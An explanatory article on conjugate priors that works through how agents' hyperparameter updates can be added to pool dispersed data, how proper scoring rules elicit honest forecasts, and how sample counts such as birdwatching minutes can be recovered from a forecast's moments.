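# Conjugate priors and the pooling of dispersed data: adding hyperparameters, sufficient statistics and recovering sample counts

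## How a prior records data, and why separate records can be added

A conjugate prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity that keeps its mathematical form when updated on data. Only a few numbers in its formula change, and they serve as a record of the data so far. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer introduced the term in their work on decision theory. People usually choose such a prior for convenience, since the updated distribution has an exact formula. The same property also lets someone pool data they have not seen. If several people start from the same conjugate prior and then see different data, adding up the changes in their numbers gives the forecast that all the data together would support.

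*Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash, 2014) gives an example in which Alice wants to know the chance of rain tomorrow. Bob tells her 80% and Carol tells her 10%. The midpoint is 45%, but if Bob spent the day studying radar images and Carol looked outside for a second, Alice's estimate should be much closer to Bob's. To combine the forecasts well, she needs to know how much each of them has seen, which she can't work out from the two percentages alone.

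The difficulty remains even when the members of a group agree. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, argues that if every member gives a hypothesis a probability of 70%, the group's probability should still depend on their priors. Suppose two people have independent evidence and the same prior. If their prior was 50%, each has found evidence for the hypothesis, and Dietrich's formula (derived below) gives the pair a probability of about 84%. If it was 90%, each has found evidence against the hypothesis, and the pair's probability should be about 38%. The pair's probability stays at 70% only if their prior was also 70%.

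### The vocabulary, with a coin

A coin of unknown bias is enough to introduce the terms. The parameter, θ, is the coin's true chance of landing heads. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ before anyone flips the coin, and the posterior is the distribution after the flips. Neither of these is yet a forecast of the next flip. To get one, take the chance of each outcome under every possible θ and average over the posterior:

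p(x | data) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

This average is the predictive distribution. For a coin it comes down to one number, the posterior mean of θ.

Estimating θ from ten coin flips requires only the number of heads and the number of flips, not the order of the results. A sufficient statistic, written φ(x), is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the parameter. For the coin, φ(x) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so adding φ over all the flips gives the number of heads. Hyperparameters are the numbers that specify one prior within a family of priors, and the name distinguishes them from the parameter θ.

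Frongillo and colleagues define a conjugate family by the way its hyperparameters move. The family has two of them, ν (which may be a list of several numbers) and n. It is conjugate if there is a statistic φ such that observing x always changes

(ν, n) into (ν + φ(x), n + 1).

This is the linear update. It is stricter than the common textbook definition of conjugacy, which requires only that the prior and posterior belong to the same family. Some well-known priors meet the textbook definition but not the stricter one. The stricter condition makes n useful because n then increases by exactly one with each observation, so it counts the observations.

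For coin flips the family is the beta distribution. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to θ^(α−1) (1−θ)^(β−1). Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the probability of what happened, which is θ for heads and 1−θ for tails. A head therefore raises the first exponent by one and a tail raises the second. After y heads in N flips,

Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + y, β + N − y).

Setting ν = α and n = α + β turns this into the linear update, and the forecast probability of heads is ν/n. The prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of θ as equally likely, has ν_0 = 1 and n_0 = 2. It affects the forecast as two imaginary flips would, one head and one tail. Other kinds of data, such as counts of events, have priors that work the same way.

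### Adding the records

Suppose m agents share the prior (ν_0, n_0), and agent i sees a set X_i of N_i observations. Applying the linear update once per observation gives the agent's posterior hyperparameters:

ν_i = ν_0 + Σ φ(x) over the x in X_i

n_i = n_0 + N_i

Subtracting the prior's hyperparameters from agent i's posterior hyperparameters gives the agent's hyperparameter update, which depends only on the agent's own data. The difference ν_i − ν_0 is the sum of the data's sufficient statistics, and n_i − n_0 is the number of observations.

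Next imagine one person who holds everybody's data. That person starts from the same prior and runs the same update through all N observations, in any order, since the order of a sum makes no difference. The result is ν_0 plus the sum of φ(x) over everything, and n_0 + N. Group that long sum by agent, and replace each agent's part with the difference just found:

ν = ν_0 + Σ (ν_i − ν_0)

n = n_0 + Σ (n_i − n_0)

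The right-hand sides contain only the prior and the agents' hyperparameters. A principal, the person who collects the reports, can therefore compute the predictive distribution at (ν, n), which is the same forecast she would make from the raw data. She also learns the total number of observations, N = Σ (n_i − n_0).

The proof uses independence when one person updates on successive observations. Multiplying by p(x | θ) each time is correct only if the earlier observations wouldn't help someone who already knew θ predict the next one. They can still help someone who doesn't know θ. If a coin's bias is unknown, for example, three heads in a row make a fourth more likely. Dietrich makes the same point with two jurors who each notice signs of guilt in a defendant. Their observations are correlated, because the first makes guilt more probable and guilt makes the second more probable, but they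 are independent given whether the defendant is guilty.

The identity doesn't depend on anything special about coins, and the part of it that concerns the prior doesn't even need conjugacy. Dietrich starts from Bayes' rule, which makes the group's posterior proportional to the prior times the probability of each person's evidence under the hypothesis. Each of those probabilities equals the person's posterior divided by the prior, times a factor that is the same for every hypothesis and so cancels. Substituting gives

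group posterior ∝ (product of the m individual posteriors) / prior^(m−1).

Pooling does not require anyone to reveal any evidence. A conjugate prior makes the computation easy because multiplying and dividing whole distributions reduces to adding and subtracting a few numbers.

*Streaming Variational Bayes* (Broderick, Boyd and colleagues, 2013) uses the same arithmetic to divide the analysis of a large document collection among several processors. In the simplest version, each processor starts from the original prior ξ_0, computes a posterior with parameter ξ_b from its own batch of documents, and sends back the difference ξ_b − ξ_0. A central machine adds the differences to ξ_0 as they arrive. The total is exact if each processor's posterior is exact. In the paper's application, a model of the topics in a text collection, exact posteriors are too hard to compute, so the processors send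 approximations and the total is approximate too.

### Why the prior has to come off each report

Suppose two agents share the prior Beta(1, 1). Agent A sees 3 heads in 4 flips of a coin, and agent B sees 1 head in 6 other flips of the same coin.

| | Heads seen | Beta distribution | (ν, n) | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common prior | none | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.500 |
| Agent A | 3 of 4 | (4, 2) | (4, 6) | 0.667 |
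| Agent B | 1 of 6 | (2, 6) | (2, 8) | 0.250 |
| Pooled | 4 of 10 | (5, 7) | (5, 12) | 0.417 |

A's hyperparameter update is (3, 4) and B's is (1, 6), which add up to (4, 10). Adding the prior, (1, 2), back once gives (5, 12), so the forecast is 5/12, or about 0.417. The principal recovers the number of flips by subtracting the prior's 2 from 12, which gives 10.

Averaging the two forecasts instead gives 0.458, which is too high because it gives A's four flips the same weight as B's six. Adding the two posteriors without subtracting anything gives (6, 14) and a forecast of 0.429, which is closer but still wrong. The n of 14 should be 12, because A's and B's posteriors each include the prior's two imaginary flips, so the sum counts them twice.

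With two agents the error is small, but with m agents the sum counts the prior m times, which can outweigh the data. Suppose fifty people start from a Beta(1, 1) prior and each see one flip, which lands heads. Each then holds Beta(2, 1) and forecasts 0.667. Fifty heads in fifty flips should give a pooled forecast of 51/52, about 0.98. Adding the hyperparameters without subtracting the repeated priors gives Beta(100, 50), which still forecasts 0.667. The forecast would be the same with five thousand people, because each person's prior adds two imaginary flips for every real one.

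Dividing by the prior's density, as in Dietrich's formula, changes nothing when the prior is Beta(1, 1), because that density is flat. A's θ³(1−θ) times B's θ(1−θ)⁵ is θ⁴(1−θ)⁶, which is already Beta(5, 7). The prior's hyperparameters must still be subtracted when A's and B's are added, because each hyperparameter is one larger than its exponent, so a flat prior has exponents of zero but hyperparameters of one.

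A suitably weighted average can also recover the distribution that one would learn from all the sources' data combined, which is the same target Maynard-Reid and Chajewska (2013) set in *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs*. Their motivating case is a group of doctors who no longer remember individual patients but have each formed a fair picture of their field, some over much longer careers than others. If the sources report the frequencies they observed, weighting each report by that source's share of the data gives exactly the combined distribution. In the coin example, this is 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.4, or four heads in ten. If the sources have also used priors, the formula needs an extra term to remove each source's prior, and this correction shrinks as the data grow.

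Their method requires a good estimate of each source's share from somewhere else. Hyperparameters provide the shares directly, since n_i − n_0 is agent i's sample count. This seems to be the main practical advantage of asking for hyperparameters.

### Making honest reports pay

A principal who can't inspect the data needs some reason to believe the agents' reports. The standard approach is to pay each agent according to how well the agent's report fits a check observation, which the principal obtains herself and which is drawn independently from the same distribution as the agents' data. The payment formula has to be a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this as a reward S(P, x) for quoting the distribution P when x happens, such that a forecaster who believes Q expects a strictly higher reward from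 quoting Q than from quoting any other distribution.

Some payments that look reasonable reward an agent for misreporting its belief. Suppose the principal fines agent A the distance between its forecast and the outcome, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and A believes the probability of heads is 2/3. If A reports r, its expected fine is (2/3)(1 − r) + (1/3)r, or 2/3 − r/3. This is smallest at r = 1, so A does best by claiming to be certain of heads.

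The logarithmic rule pays log p(x), the logarithm of the probability the report gave to the actual outcome. A's expected payment is now (2/3) log r + (1/3) log(1 − r). Its slope is (2/3)/r − (1/3)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = 2/3, so the honest report is the best one. The rule works for any number of outcomes. Its penalty for overconfidence is severe, because the payment falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

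The quadratic rule pays 2rx − r², where r is a reported mean and x is the observed number. If the agent's true expectation is μ, the expected payment is

2rμ − r² = μ² − (r − μ)².

Shading the report lowers the agent's expected score by the square of the distance from the truth. A expects a score of 0.444 for reporting 2/3 and 0.39 for reporting 0.9. The rule is squared error in another form, because 2rx − r² = x² − (r − x)², and the agent has no influence on x². Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that adding a term that depends only on the outcome never changes which report is best. They trace the quadratic rule to Brier in 1950 and the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952. Like most recent work, they write scores as penalties to minimize, so their formulas have the opposite signs.

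The quadratic rule elicits only the mean of the distribution. The principal can also elicit the second moment by applying the rule to x². But she needs (ν_i, n_i), and in some families, such as coin flips, she can't work them out even from a complete forecast.

### What the rule assumes

The pooling identity is exact under its assumptions, and the arithmetic gives no warning when one of them is false.

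This method requires the agents to share a prior that the principal knows. Suppose B had started from Beta(5, 5), perhaps because B believed that most coins are close to fair. One head in six flips then gives Beta(6, 10). The principal subtracts (1, 1), concludes that B saw 5 heads in 14 flips, and gets a pooled estimate of 0.45 from 18 flips instead of the actual 10. If the agents' priors differ but the principal knows each one, she can subtract each agent's own prior and then add hers once, as Maynard-Reid and Chajewska do.

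The model also has to be right. If A and B were flipping different coins, the sum would still be (5, 12), because the totals don't show that A got heads three times out of four and B only once in six. (These results don't prove that there were two coins. If a single coin gave four heads in the ten flips, A would get three or more of them about 12% of the time.) Frongillo and colleagues concede that recovering hyperparameters from forecasts appears to have no guarantees when the model is slightly wrong about the prior, the distribution of the data or the independence assumption. Where possible, they prefer to ask for quantities such as the mean and second moment, from which the principal would still learn something true about the agent's beliefs if the model failed.

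The data must also be independent given θ, and no observation may appear in two agents' records. Suppose A and B both saw two of the flips, one head and one tail. Then there are only 8 distinct flips, 3 of them heads, and the correct forecast is 4/10, but the rule still returns 0.417 and 10 flips. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska also assume separate samples. They think this is plausible for doctors, who mostly see different patients, but not for sources that witness the same event.

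Finally, the agents have to report honestly. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best choice for an agent who wants the highest expected payment and has no other stake in what the principal concludes. A risk-averse agent, or one who stands to gain from a particular forecast, may still misreport.

Independence may be the hardest of these to do without. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) study a principal who hears two experts' probabilities for a yes-or-no event and doesn't know their prior. They measure the most her squared error can exceed that of someone who knows the whole model and sees all the experts' information. If the experts' information can be related in any way, the best guarantee is 0.25, which she can get by ignoring both experts and always answering one half. Knowing how each expert's forecasts are distributed doesn't improve it.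 If the experts' information is independent given the underlying state, a simple rule that combines the log odds of the two forecasts lowers the figure to 0.0255, still without the prior. The paper cites the approach of Frongillo, Chen and Kash among the Bayesian methods that can lose robustness when the real dependence between sources differs from the one in the model.

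## Which priors update by addition, and what their two numbers mean

Raiffa recalled in an interview with Fienberg (2008) that when he and Schlaifer taught Bayesian statistics at Harvard Business School in the late 1950s, some people objected that it was too hard to use. They looked for ways to simplify the calculations, and for many common models they found a rule that turns a prior into a posterior by algebra alone. They published it in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Statisticians had used special cases since the nineteenth century, but Fienberg found no earlier source that set out the general method.

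*A Compendium of Conjugate Priors* (Fink, 1997) describes how to build such a prior. The method starts with the probability of the data as a function of the parameter and drops any factor that doesn't involve the parameter. The remaining expression depends on the data only through a sufficient statistic. Replacing that statistic with adjustable hyperparameters gives the shape of the prior.

### Multiplying the prior by the data

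In an exponential family, the probability or density of an observation x has the form

p(x | θ) = b(x) exp(θ·φ(x) − g(θ)).

The factor b(x) doesn't involve θ, and g(θ) makes the total probability equal one. If φ(x) is a list of numbers, then so is θ, and θ·φ(x) is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, traces these families to Boltzmann and Gibbs's work on statistical mechanics in the late nineteenth century.

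To put a coin in this form, let q be its chance of heads. The probability of x (1 for heads, 0 for tails) is q^x (1−q)^(1−x), which equals exp(x log(q/(1−q)) + log(1−q)). So θ now has to be the log odds, log(q/(1−q)), instead of the chance of heads itself. Two other common models fit the same pattern:

| Data | θ | φ(x) | g(θ) | Standard prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip with chance q of heads | log(q/(1−q)) | x | log(1 + e^θ) | beta, for q |
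| Poisson count with mean λ | log λ | x | e^θ | gamma, for λ |
| Normal measurement with mean μ and variance 1 | μ | x | θ²/2 | normal, for μ |

If the variance of the normal distribution is also unknown, φ(x) becomes the pair (x, x²).

Fink's recipe gives the prior

p(θ | ν, n) ∝ exp(θ·ν − n g(θ)).

By Bayes' rule, the posterior after observing x is proportional to this prior times the probability of x. The exponents add:

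exp(θ·ν − n g(θ)) × exp(θ·φ(x) − g(θ)) = exp(θ·(ν + φ(x)) − (n + 1) g(θ)).

This is the linear update, from (ν, n) to (ν + φ(x), n + 1). The factor b(x) drops out because it is the same for every θ.

For the coin, the prior is q^ν (1−q)^(n−ν) as a density over the log odds. To get a density over q, we divide by q(1−q), which lowers each exponent by one and gives Beta(ν, n−ν). This is why the hyperparameters of a beta distribution are one larger than its exponents.

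### Why staying in the family is not enough

Under the textbook definition, a family of priors is conjugate if the resulting posteriors also belong to it. Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, points out that the family of all probability distributions meets this definition, though using that family simplifies nothing.

Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, give an example that is harder to dismiss. Choose any positive, bounded function h(q), multiply every beta density by it, and rescale each product so that it is a probability density. After y heads in N flips,

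h(q) q^(α−1) (1−q)^(β−1) becomes h(q) q^(α+y−1) (1−q)^(β+N−y−1).

The data change the exponents but not h, so the new family also contains all its own posteriors. There is a family like this for every choice of h.

Priors of this kind can be reasonable. For example, someone who thinks a coin is probably close to fair but could be a trick coin might mix Beta(50, 50) with a little Beta(1, 1). The mixture is Beta(1, 1) multiplied by a positive, bounded function of q.

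People call conjugate priors "linear" both because their hyperparameters update by addition and because the posterior mean is a linear function of the data, a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean. Multiplying the prior by h preserves the additive update but does not, in general, keep the posterior mean linear.

Suppose everyone believes coins favoring heads are more common than coins favoring tails. Their prior is Beta(1, 1) times an h that is 1 for q below one half and 3 for q above it. If agents A and B see the flips from the earlier example, their hyperparameter updates are still (3, 4) and (1, 6). Adding these to the prior's hyperparameters gives Beta(5, 7) times h, which is the posterior of someone who saw all ten flips. Dietrich's formula gives the same answer, because multiplying the two posteriors gives h², and dividing by the prior removes one h.

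The forecast rises from 0.417 without h to about 0.477 with it. A principal who knows h can compute the second figure by integrating over q, but not by dividing ν by n.

Two flips are enough to show that linearity fails. With the Beta(1, 1) prior, the forecast is 0.25 after no heads, 0.50 after one and 0.75 after two, so each head adds 0.25. With h, the forecasts are 0.325, 0.594 and 0.784. The first head adds 0.269 and the second only 0.190, so no fixed pair of weights on the prior mean and the sample mean can produce all three forecasts.

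Multiplying by h also makes the prior's n_0 arbitrary. Beta(2, 2) has n_0 = 4, but it can also be written as Beta(1, 1) multiplied by a constant times q(1−q), which gives n_0 = 2. Under either description, n_i − n_0 is the number of flips agent i saw, provided that everyone uses the same one. A principal can therefore recover sample counts even though n_0 depends on the description chosen.

### The prior mean and the prior sample size

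For the standard priors, where h is constant, Diaconis and Ylvisaker show when the two hyperparameters have a meaning. They assume that the exponential family is regular, meaning that the set of usable values of θ includes none of its boundary.

The prior must be proper, meaning that its density has a finite integral and can be rescaled to integrate to one. It is proper if n_0 is positive and ν_0/n_0 lies strictly inside the range of possible averages of φ(x). (In several dimensions, this range is the convex hull of the possible values.) For a coin, ν_0/n_0 must be between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to both beta parameters being positive. For Poisson counts, it must be above 0. When θ can be any real number, as in both these cases, no other hyperparameters give a proper prior.

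Under the same conditions, ν/n is the expected value of φ(x) for the next observation. In one dimension the proof is short. For any given θ, the mean of φ(x) is the derivative g′(θ), as Strimmer shows; for the coin this derivative is q. Now differentiate the prior:

d/dθ exp(θν − n g(θ)) = (ν − n g′(θ)) exp(θν − n g(θ)).

Integrating both sides over θ turns the left side into the density at the top of the range minus the density at the bottom. Both are zero, so the average of ν − n g′(θ) over the prior is zero, and the average of g′(θ) is ν/n. Diaconis and Ylvisaker describe this result as folklore that already had a proof in one dimension, and they proved it in any number of dimensions.

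The linear update now gives the posterior mean. Write x_0 for the prior mean ν_0/n_0, and x̄ for the average of φ(x) over N observations. Then

posterior mean = (ν_0 + Σ φ(x)) / (n_0 + N) = (n_0 x_0 + N x̄) / (n_0 + N).

The forecast gives the prior mean weight n_0 and the sample mean weight N. In this sense n_0 is a prior sample size, because the prior affects the forecast as n_0 observations with an average of x_0 would. Actuaries have used linear predictions of this kind since 1920, under the name "credibility theory".

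Agent A's three heads in four flips moved the forecast from 0.5 to 0.667. With a Beta(50, 50) prior, which counts as 100 flips, they would have moved it only to 0.51. For normal data, Fink's formula for the posterior mean gives a prior sample size of n_0 = σ²/v, where σ² is the variance of a single measurement and v is the variance of the prior. This number need not be whole. If measurements have a variance of 4 and the prior has a variance of 1, the prior counts as four measurements.

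When φ(x) has several components, they all share a single n_0. Someone who knows a lot about the average of some measurements but little about their spread can't express this with the standard prior. Diaconis and Ylvisaker considered giving the components different weights, and found that the posterior means then stay linear only if g(θ) has a special form, such as a sum of separate functions, one for each component.

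Geyer uses imaginary data to argue for conjugate priors. Someone who starts with ν = 0 and n = 0, a prior that is flat over θ, will have a posterior in the standard family whatever data they collect from the model. Geyer concludes that these priors represent uncertainty that actual data could produce, while a normal prior can have thinner tails than any finite amount of data would justify. For the coin, the flat prior over the log odds is Beta(0, 0), which is improper, and one head and one tail turn it into Beta(1, 1). As Geyer acknowledges, the argument depends on starting from a flat prior. It also depends on the scale, since someone who thinks ignorance means a flat prior over q would say Beta(1, 1) contains no data. The weighted average doesn't depend on this choice, because Beta(1, 1) gives its own mean a weight of two flips either way.

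The value of n_0 also depends on what counts as one observation. Suppose that each observation is the number of heads before the first tail. This has a geometric distribution, with probability q^x (1−q), so θ is log q and must be negative. The standard prior on q is now Beta(ν, n + 1). An ordinary choice such as Beta(½, ½) has n_0 = −½ here, whereas for single flips it has n_0 = 1. A negative n_0 can't be a sample size, and ν_0/n_0 is −1, although the expected number of heads under this prior is infinite. Diaconis and Ylvisaker mention the geometric distribution as a case where a prior with a negative n_0 is proper, so Geyer's notes go too far in presenting a positive n as necessary for a proper prior in every regular family. Pooling is unaffected, because each observation still adds one to n.

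Hornik and Grün (2014), in *On standard conjugate families for natural exponential families*, found more cases like this among families where θ has a bounded range. They also proved that the posterior mean is never linear in the data for a class of non-regular families, in which the range of θ includes its boundary. The proof above fails for these families because the prior density doesn't fall to zero at the boundary. Their hyperparameters still update linearly, so they are another example, this time without any h, of a linear update that doesn't give a linear posterior mean.

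### Working back from forecasts to the prior

If someone's forecasts are weighted averages, does it follow that they hold the standard prior? Diaconis and Ylvisaker prove that it does when the possible observations fill an interval (or an open region, in several dimensions), the family is regular and the prior isn't concentrated on a single point. One observation is enough. If the posterior mean is ax + b for every possible x, the prior must be the standard one with

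n_0 = (1 − a)/a and ν_0 = b/a.

So the slope determines the prior sample size. If raising the observation by one unit always raises a person's expectation by a fifth of a unit, their prior counts as much as four observations.

Real forecasts will be only approximately linear. *Multivariate Priors and the Linearity of Optimal Bayesian Estimators under Gaussian Noise* (2024) cites results showing that, for normal and Poisson data, a nearly linear posterior mean implies a prior close to the standard one. These results are specific to means. *Functional uniqueness and stability of Gaussian priors in optimal L1 estimation* (2025) notes that, with Poisson data, the gamma prior gives linear posterior means but not linear posterior medians.

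For coin flips the converse is much weaker. With a single flip, any prior at all gives a linear posterior mean, because there are only two possible results and a line can pass through any two points. With N flips, the posterior mean after y heads is

(average of q^(y+1) (1−q)^(N−y)) / (average of q^y (1−q)^(N−y)),

where both averages are over the prior. Multiplying out the brackets leaves no power of q higher than N + 1. The forecasts therefore depend only on the prior's first N + 1 moments, the averages of q, q² and so on up to q^(N+1). Any prior that shares these moments with a beta distribution gives the same forecasts as the beta.

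Consider a factory that makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one with a 0.211 chance of heads and the other with a 0.789 chance (exactly ½ ± 1/√12). This two-point prior has the same first three moments as Beta(1, 1), so the forecasts agree for up to two flips and then separate:

| Flips seen | Heads | Forecast from Beta(1, 1) | Forecast from the two-point prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
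| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.778 |

The difference can become large. Suppose a principal sees only forecasts based on two flips, assumes the prior is Beta(1, 1), and then pools reports that add up to 60 heads in 100 flips. She will forecast 0.598. Someone who knows about the factory will be almost certain that the coin is the second kind and will forecast 0.789.

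Diaconis and Ylvisaker show that the full converse holds for coins under a stronger condition. If the posterior mean is linear for every number of flips, and the prior isn't concentrated on a single point, the prior must be a beta distribution. Each additional flip fixes one more moment, and the complete list of moments determines a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The same argument works for data with more than two categories, where the standard prior is the Dirichlet distribution.

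The converse is easier to prove for counts without an upper limit, because one observation can take infinitely many values. Diaconis and Ylvisaker proved it for some of these models, including the negative binomial, and credited the Poisson case to earlier work by Johnson. Chou's *Characterization of Conjugate Priors for Discrete Exponential Families* (2001) later covered the Poisson and several other discrete families with a single theorem.

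### Which models have a summary of fixed size

The derivation of the linear update assumed an exponential family, so it doesn't show whether other models could also update by addition. If a model does, its posterior depends on the data only through the sum of φ(x) and the number of observations. The posterior divided by the prior is proportional to the likelihood, so the sum and the count form a sufficient statistic. Its dimension is small and doesn't grow with the amount of data.

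Darmois, Koopman and Pitman independently proved in 1935 and 1936 that, under certain conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as the data grow. This result is usually called the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem.

The most important condition is that the support, the set of values x can take, must not depend on the parameter. Harold Jeffreys left this out when he stated the theorem, and *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that his version is therefore false. The uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown maximum is a counterexample, because its support depends on the maximum, yet the largest observation and the count are a sufficient summary of any sample.

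The densities also have to be smooth. According to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971), Pitman and Koopman assumed that the density was differentiable in both x and the parameter. Some such condition seems necessary. A related theorem holds for densities with continuous derivatives, but Denny (1969) showed in *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics* that it fails for densities that are merely Lipschitz, meaning that their steepness is limited but they can have corners.

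Another way to get a theorem is to put the condition on the summary. Without one, a single number could store a whole sample by interleaving the observations' decimal digits, and anyone could separate them again later. That number would be a sufficient statistic for every model, but a useless one. *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families* (Hipp, 1974) rules this out by requiring the summary to be locally Lipschitz, so that a small change in the data can't make it jump. If a locally Lipschitz summary reduces two or more observations to one number and is sufficient, and the observations have positive densities on the whole real line, then the family must be exponential.

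Smoothness has no obvious meaning for discrete data, so the theorem takes another form. Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, assumes a countable set of outcomes, each with positive probability for every parameter value. If the family isn't exponential, there is an infinite set of outcomes on which any sufficient statistic must preserve everything about the sample except its order.

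Agents whose model is not an exponential family can still pool what they know with Dietrich's formula, but usually not by adding a few numbers. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has much heavier tails. If its center is unknown, the shortest sufficient summary of a sample is the full sorted list of observations, so each agent would have to send either that list or an entire posterior curve.

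## Counting birds: recovering observation time from a forecast

Counts of events are much easier to pool. Frongillo and colleagues imagine that eBird, which collects birdwatchers' sightings, wants to know how many birds of one species people see per minute. It also needs to know how long each person watched, so that it can give more weight to those who watched longer. They show that eBird could work out this time from a person's forecast, as long as the forecast contains more information than just the expected number of birds.

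The real eBird asks contributors how long they spent birding, as an eBird help page explains. The method is more useful when nobody recorded the time, or when the principal doesn't want to rely on a figure she can't check.

### From birds and minutes to a forecast

The model is the Poisson distribution, a common choice for counting events in a fixed period. If λ is the true average number of birds per minute, the probability of seeing x birds in one minute is

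p(x | λ) = λ^x e^(−λ) / x!

The conjugate prior is the gamma distribution, with density

p(λ | ν, n) = n^ν λ^(ν−1) e^(−nλ) / Γ(ν).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, and Γ(ν) is there only to make the density integrate to one. Observing x birds in a minute changes (ν, n) to (ν + x, n + 1), so ν is the running total of birds and n is the running total of minutes.

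Averaging p(x | λ) over the gamma distribution gives the forecast for the next minute:

p(x | ν, n) = [Γ(ν + x) / (Γ(ν) x!)] × (n/(n + 1))^ν × (1/(n + 1))^x.

This is a negative binomial distribution. When ν is a whole number, it is also the distribution of the number of tails before the νth head, for a coin that lands heads with probability n/(n + 1).

Suppose the common prior is (2, 1), as if everyone had already seen 2 birds in 1 minute. Agent A then sees 12 birds in 4 minutes, and agent B sees 18 in a separate 9 minutes. In the table, the second moment is the expected value of x².

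| | Birds seen | Minutes | (ν, n) | Expected birds per minute | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common prior | 0 | 0 | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Agent A | 12 | 4 | (14, 5) | 2.80 | 11.20 |
| Agent B | 18 | 9 | (20, 10) | 2.00 | 6.20 |
| Pooled | 30 | 13 | (32, 14) | 2.29 | 7.67 |

The pooled forecast is 32/14, or about 2.29 birds per minute. A simple average of A's and B's expected numbers would be 2.4.

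eBird can't use the expected number alone to work out how long someone watched. After nine minutes of watching, B expects 2 birds per minute, as does someone who knows only the prior. But B's second moment is 6.2, while the other person's is 8.

### Working back to the minutes

Frongillo and colleagues propose a protocol in which eBird announces that a representative will count birds for one minute tomorrow. Each birdwatcher reports the expected value of the count, μ1, and of its square, μ2. After the count, eBird pays for both reports using the quadratic rule.

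These two numbers are enough because the variance of the forecast has two parts. Even someone who knew λ exactly couldn't predict the next count exactly, and the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. Someone who doesn't know λ is also uncertain about λ itself, and watching for longer reduces this part. The total variance is

ν/n + ν/n².

The first term is the mean of the forecast, μ1. The second is the variance of the gamma distribution, which equals μ1/n. Subtracting the mean from the variance therefore leaves μ1/n, and dividing μ1 by the result gives n. Since the variance is μ2 − μ1²,

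n = μ1 / (μ2 − μ1² − μ1) and ν = nμ1.

For A, n = 2.8 / (11.2 − 7.84 − 2.8) = 2.8/0.56 = 5 and ν = 14. Subtracting the prior leaves 12 birds in 4 minutes. For B, n = 2/0.2 = 10 and ν = 20, which leaves 18 birds in 9 minutes after subtracting the prior. eBird then adds both hyperparameter updates to the prior as usual.

The preprint and the published version of the paper by Frongillo and colleagues both misprint this formula with plus signs in the denominator. The moments they give, μ1 = ν/n and μ2 = ν(ν + n + 1)/n², lead to minus signs. With plus signs, A's n would be about 0.13, less than the prior's 1, so A would have watched for a negative length of time.

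### What one check observation can reveal

Frongillo and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that no payment that rewards the truth can extract anything the principal couldn't compute from the agent's forecast. Asking for ν and n directly may seem simpler, but it would give the principal no additional information.

The payment can depend only on the report and the check observation. To find the expected payment from a report, an agent needs the probability of each possible check observation and nothing else, and those probabilities are the forecast. Two agents with the same forecast therefore expect the same payment from any given report. A report that is best for one is also best for the other, even if one has watched for a minute and the other for a year. (If several reports tie for best, the agents might choose different ones, but the payment gives them no reason to.)

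Scoring each agent's whole distribution over λ against a randomly drawn rate doesn't get around this. If the principal counts x birds, updates the prior to (2 + x, 2), and draws the rate from that gamma distribution, agents do best by reporting the distribution of the rate she will draw, which isn't their own posterior. A expects x to average 2.8, and so expects the drawn rate to average (2 + 2.8)/2 = 2.4, although A's own expectation for λ is 2.8. Frongillo and colleagues point out that a scheme like this can succeed only where the principal could already have computed the agent's posterior from the forecast.

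Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) found a similar obstacle in machine learning in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. None of the broad kinds of loss function they consider, when applied to single outcomes, rewards a model for faithfully reporting a distribution over probability distributions.

### When forecasts are enough for pooling

The principal can get only forecasts, so she needs to know when they are enough. Theorem 2 of the paper gives the exact condition, which concerns the pairs (ν, n) that some set of data could produce from the common prior. She can always compute the pooled forecast if and only if any two of these pairs that give the same forecast now would still give matching forecasts after any further data.

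To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose the principal has obtained A's and B's forecasts with a strictly proper scoring rule. She may not know which data produced them, but she can invent a data set for each agent that would have led to the same forecast, and then pool the two sets.

Now we replace B's invented data with B's real data, treating A's invented data as further data. By assumption, two pairs that give the same forecast still do so after further data, so the pooled forecast stays the same. Next we replace A's invented data with A's real data, this time treating B's real data as the further data. The pooled forecast again stays the same, and the pool now contains only real data. With more agents, we apply the same argument to one agent at a time.

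The condition is also necessary. If it fails, there are two data sets that lead to the same forecast, but to different forecasts once certain further data are added to each. Suppose B saw one of these data sets and A saw only the further data. By Lemma 1, the principal learns nothing from B beyond the forecast, so the reports give her the same information whichever data set B saw. But the correct pooled forecast depends on which one B saw, so any answer she computes from the reports is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

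Corollary 3 gives a simpler test. The condition holds if different pairs of hyperparameters always give different forecasts. Bird counts pass because the forecast's first two moments determine ν and n, but coin flips fail because a forecast of one half could follow two flips or two thousand.

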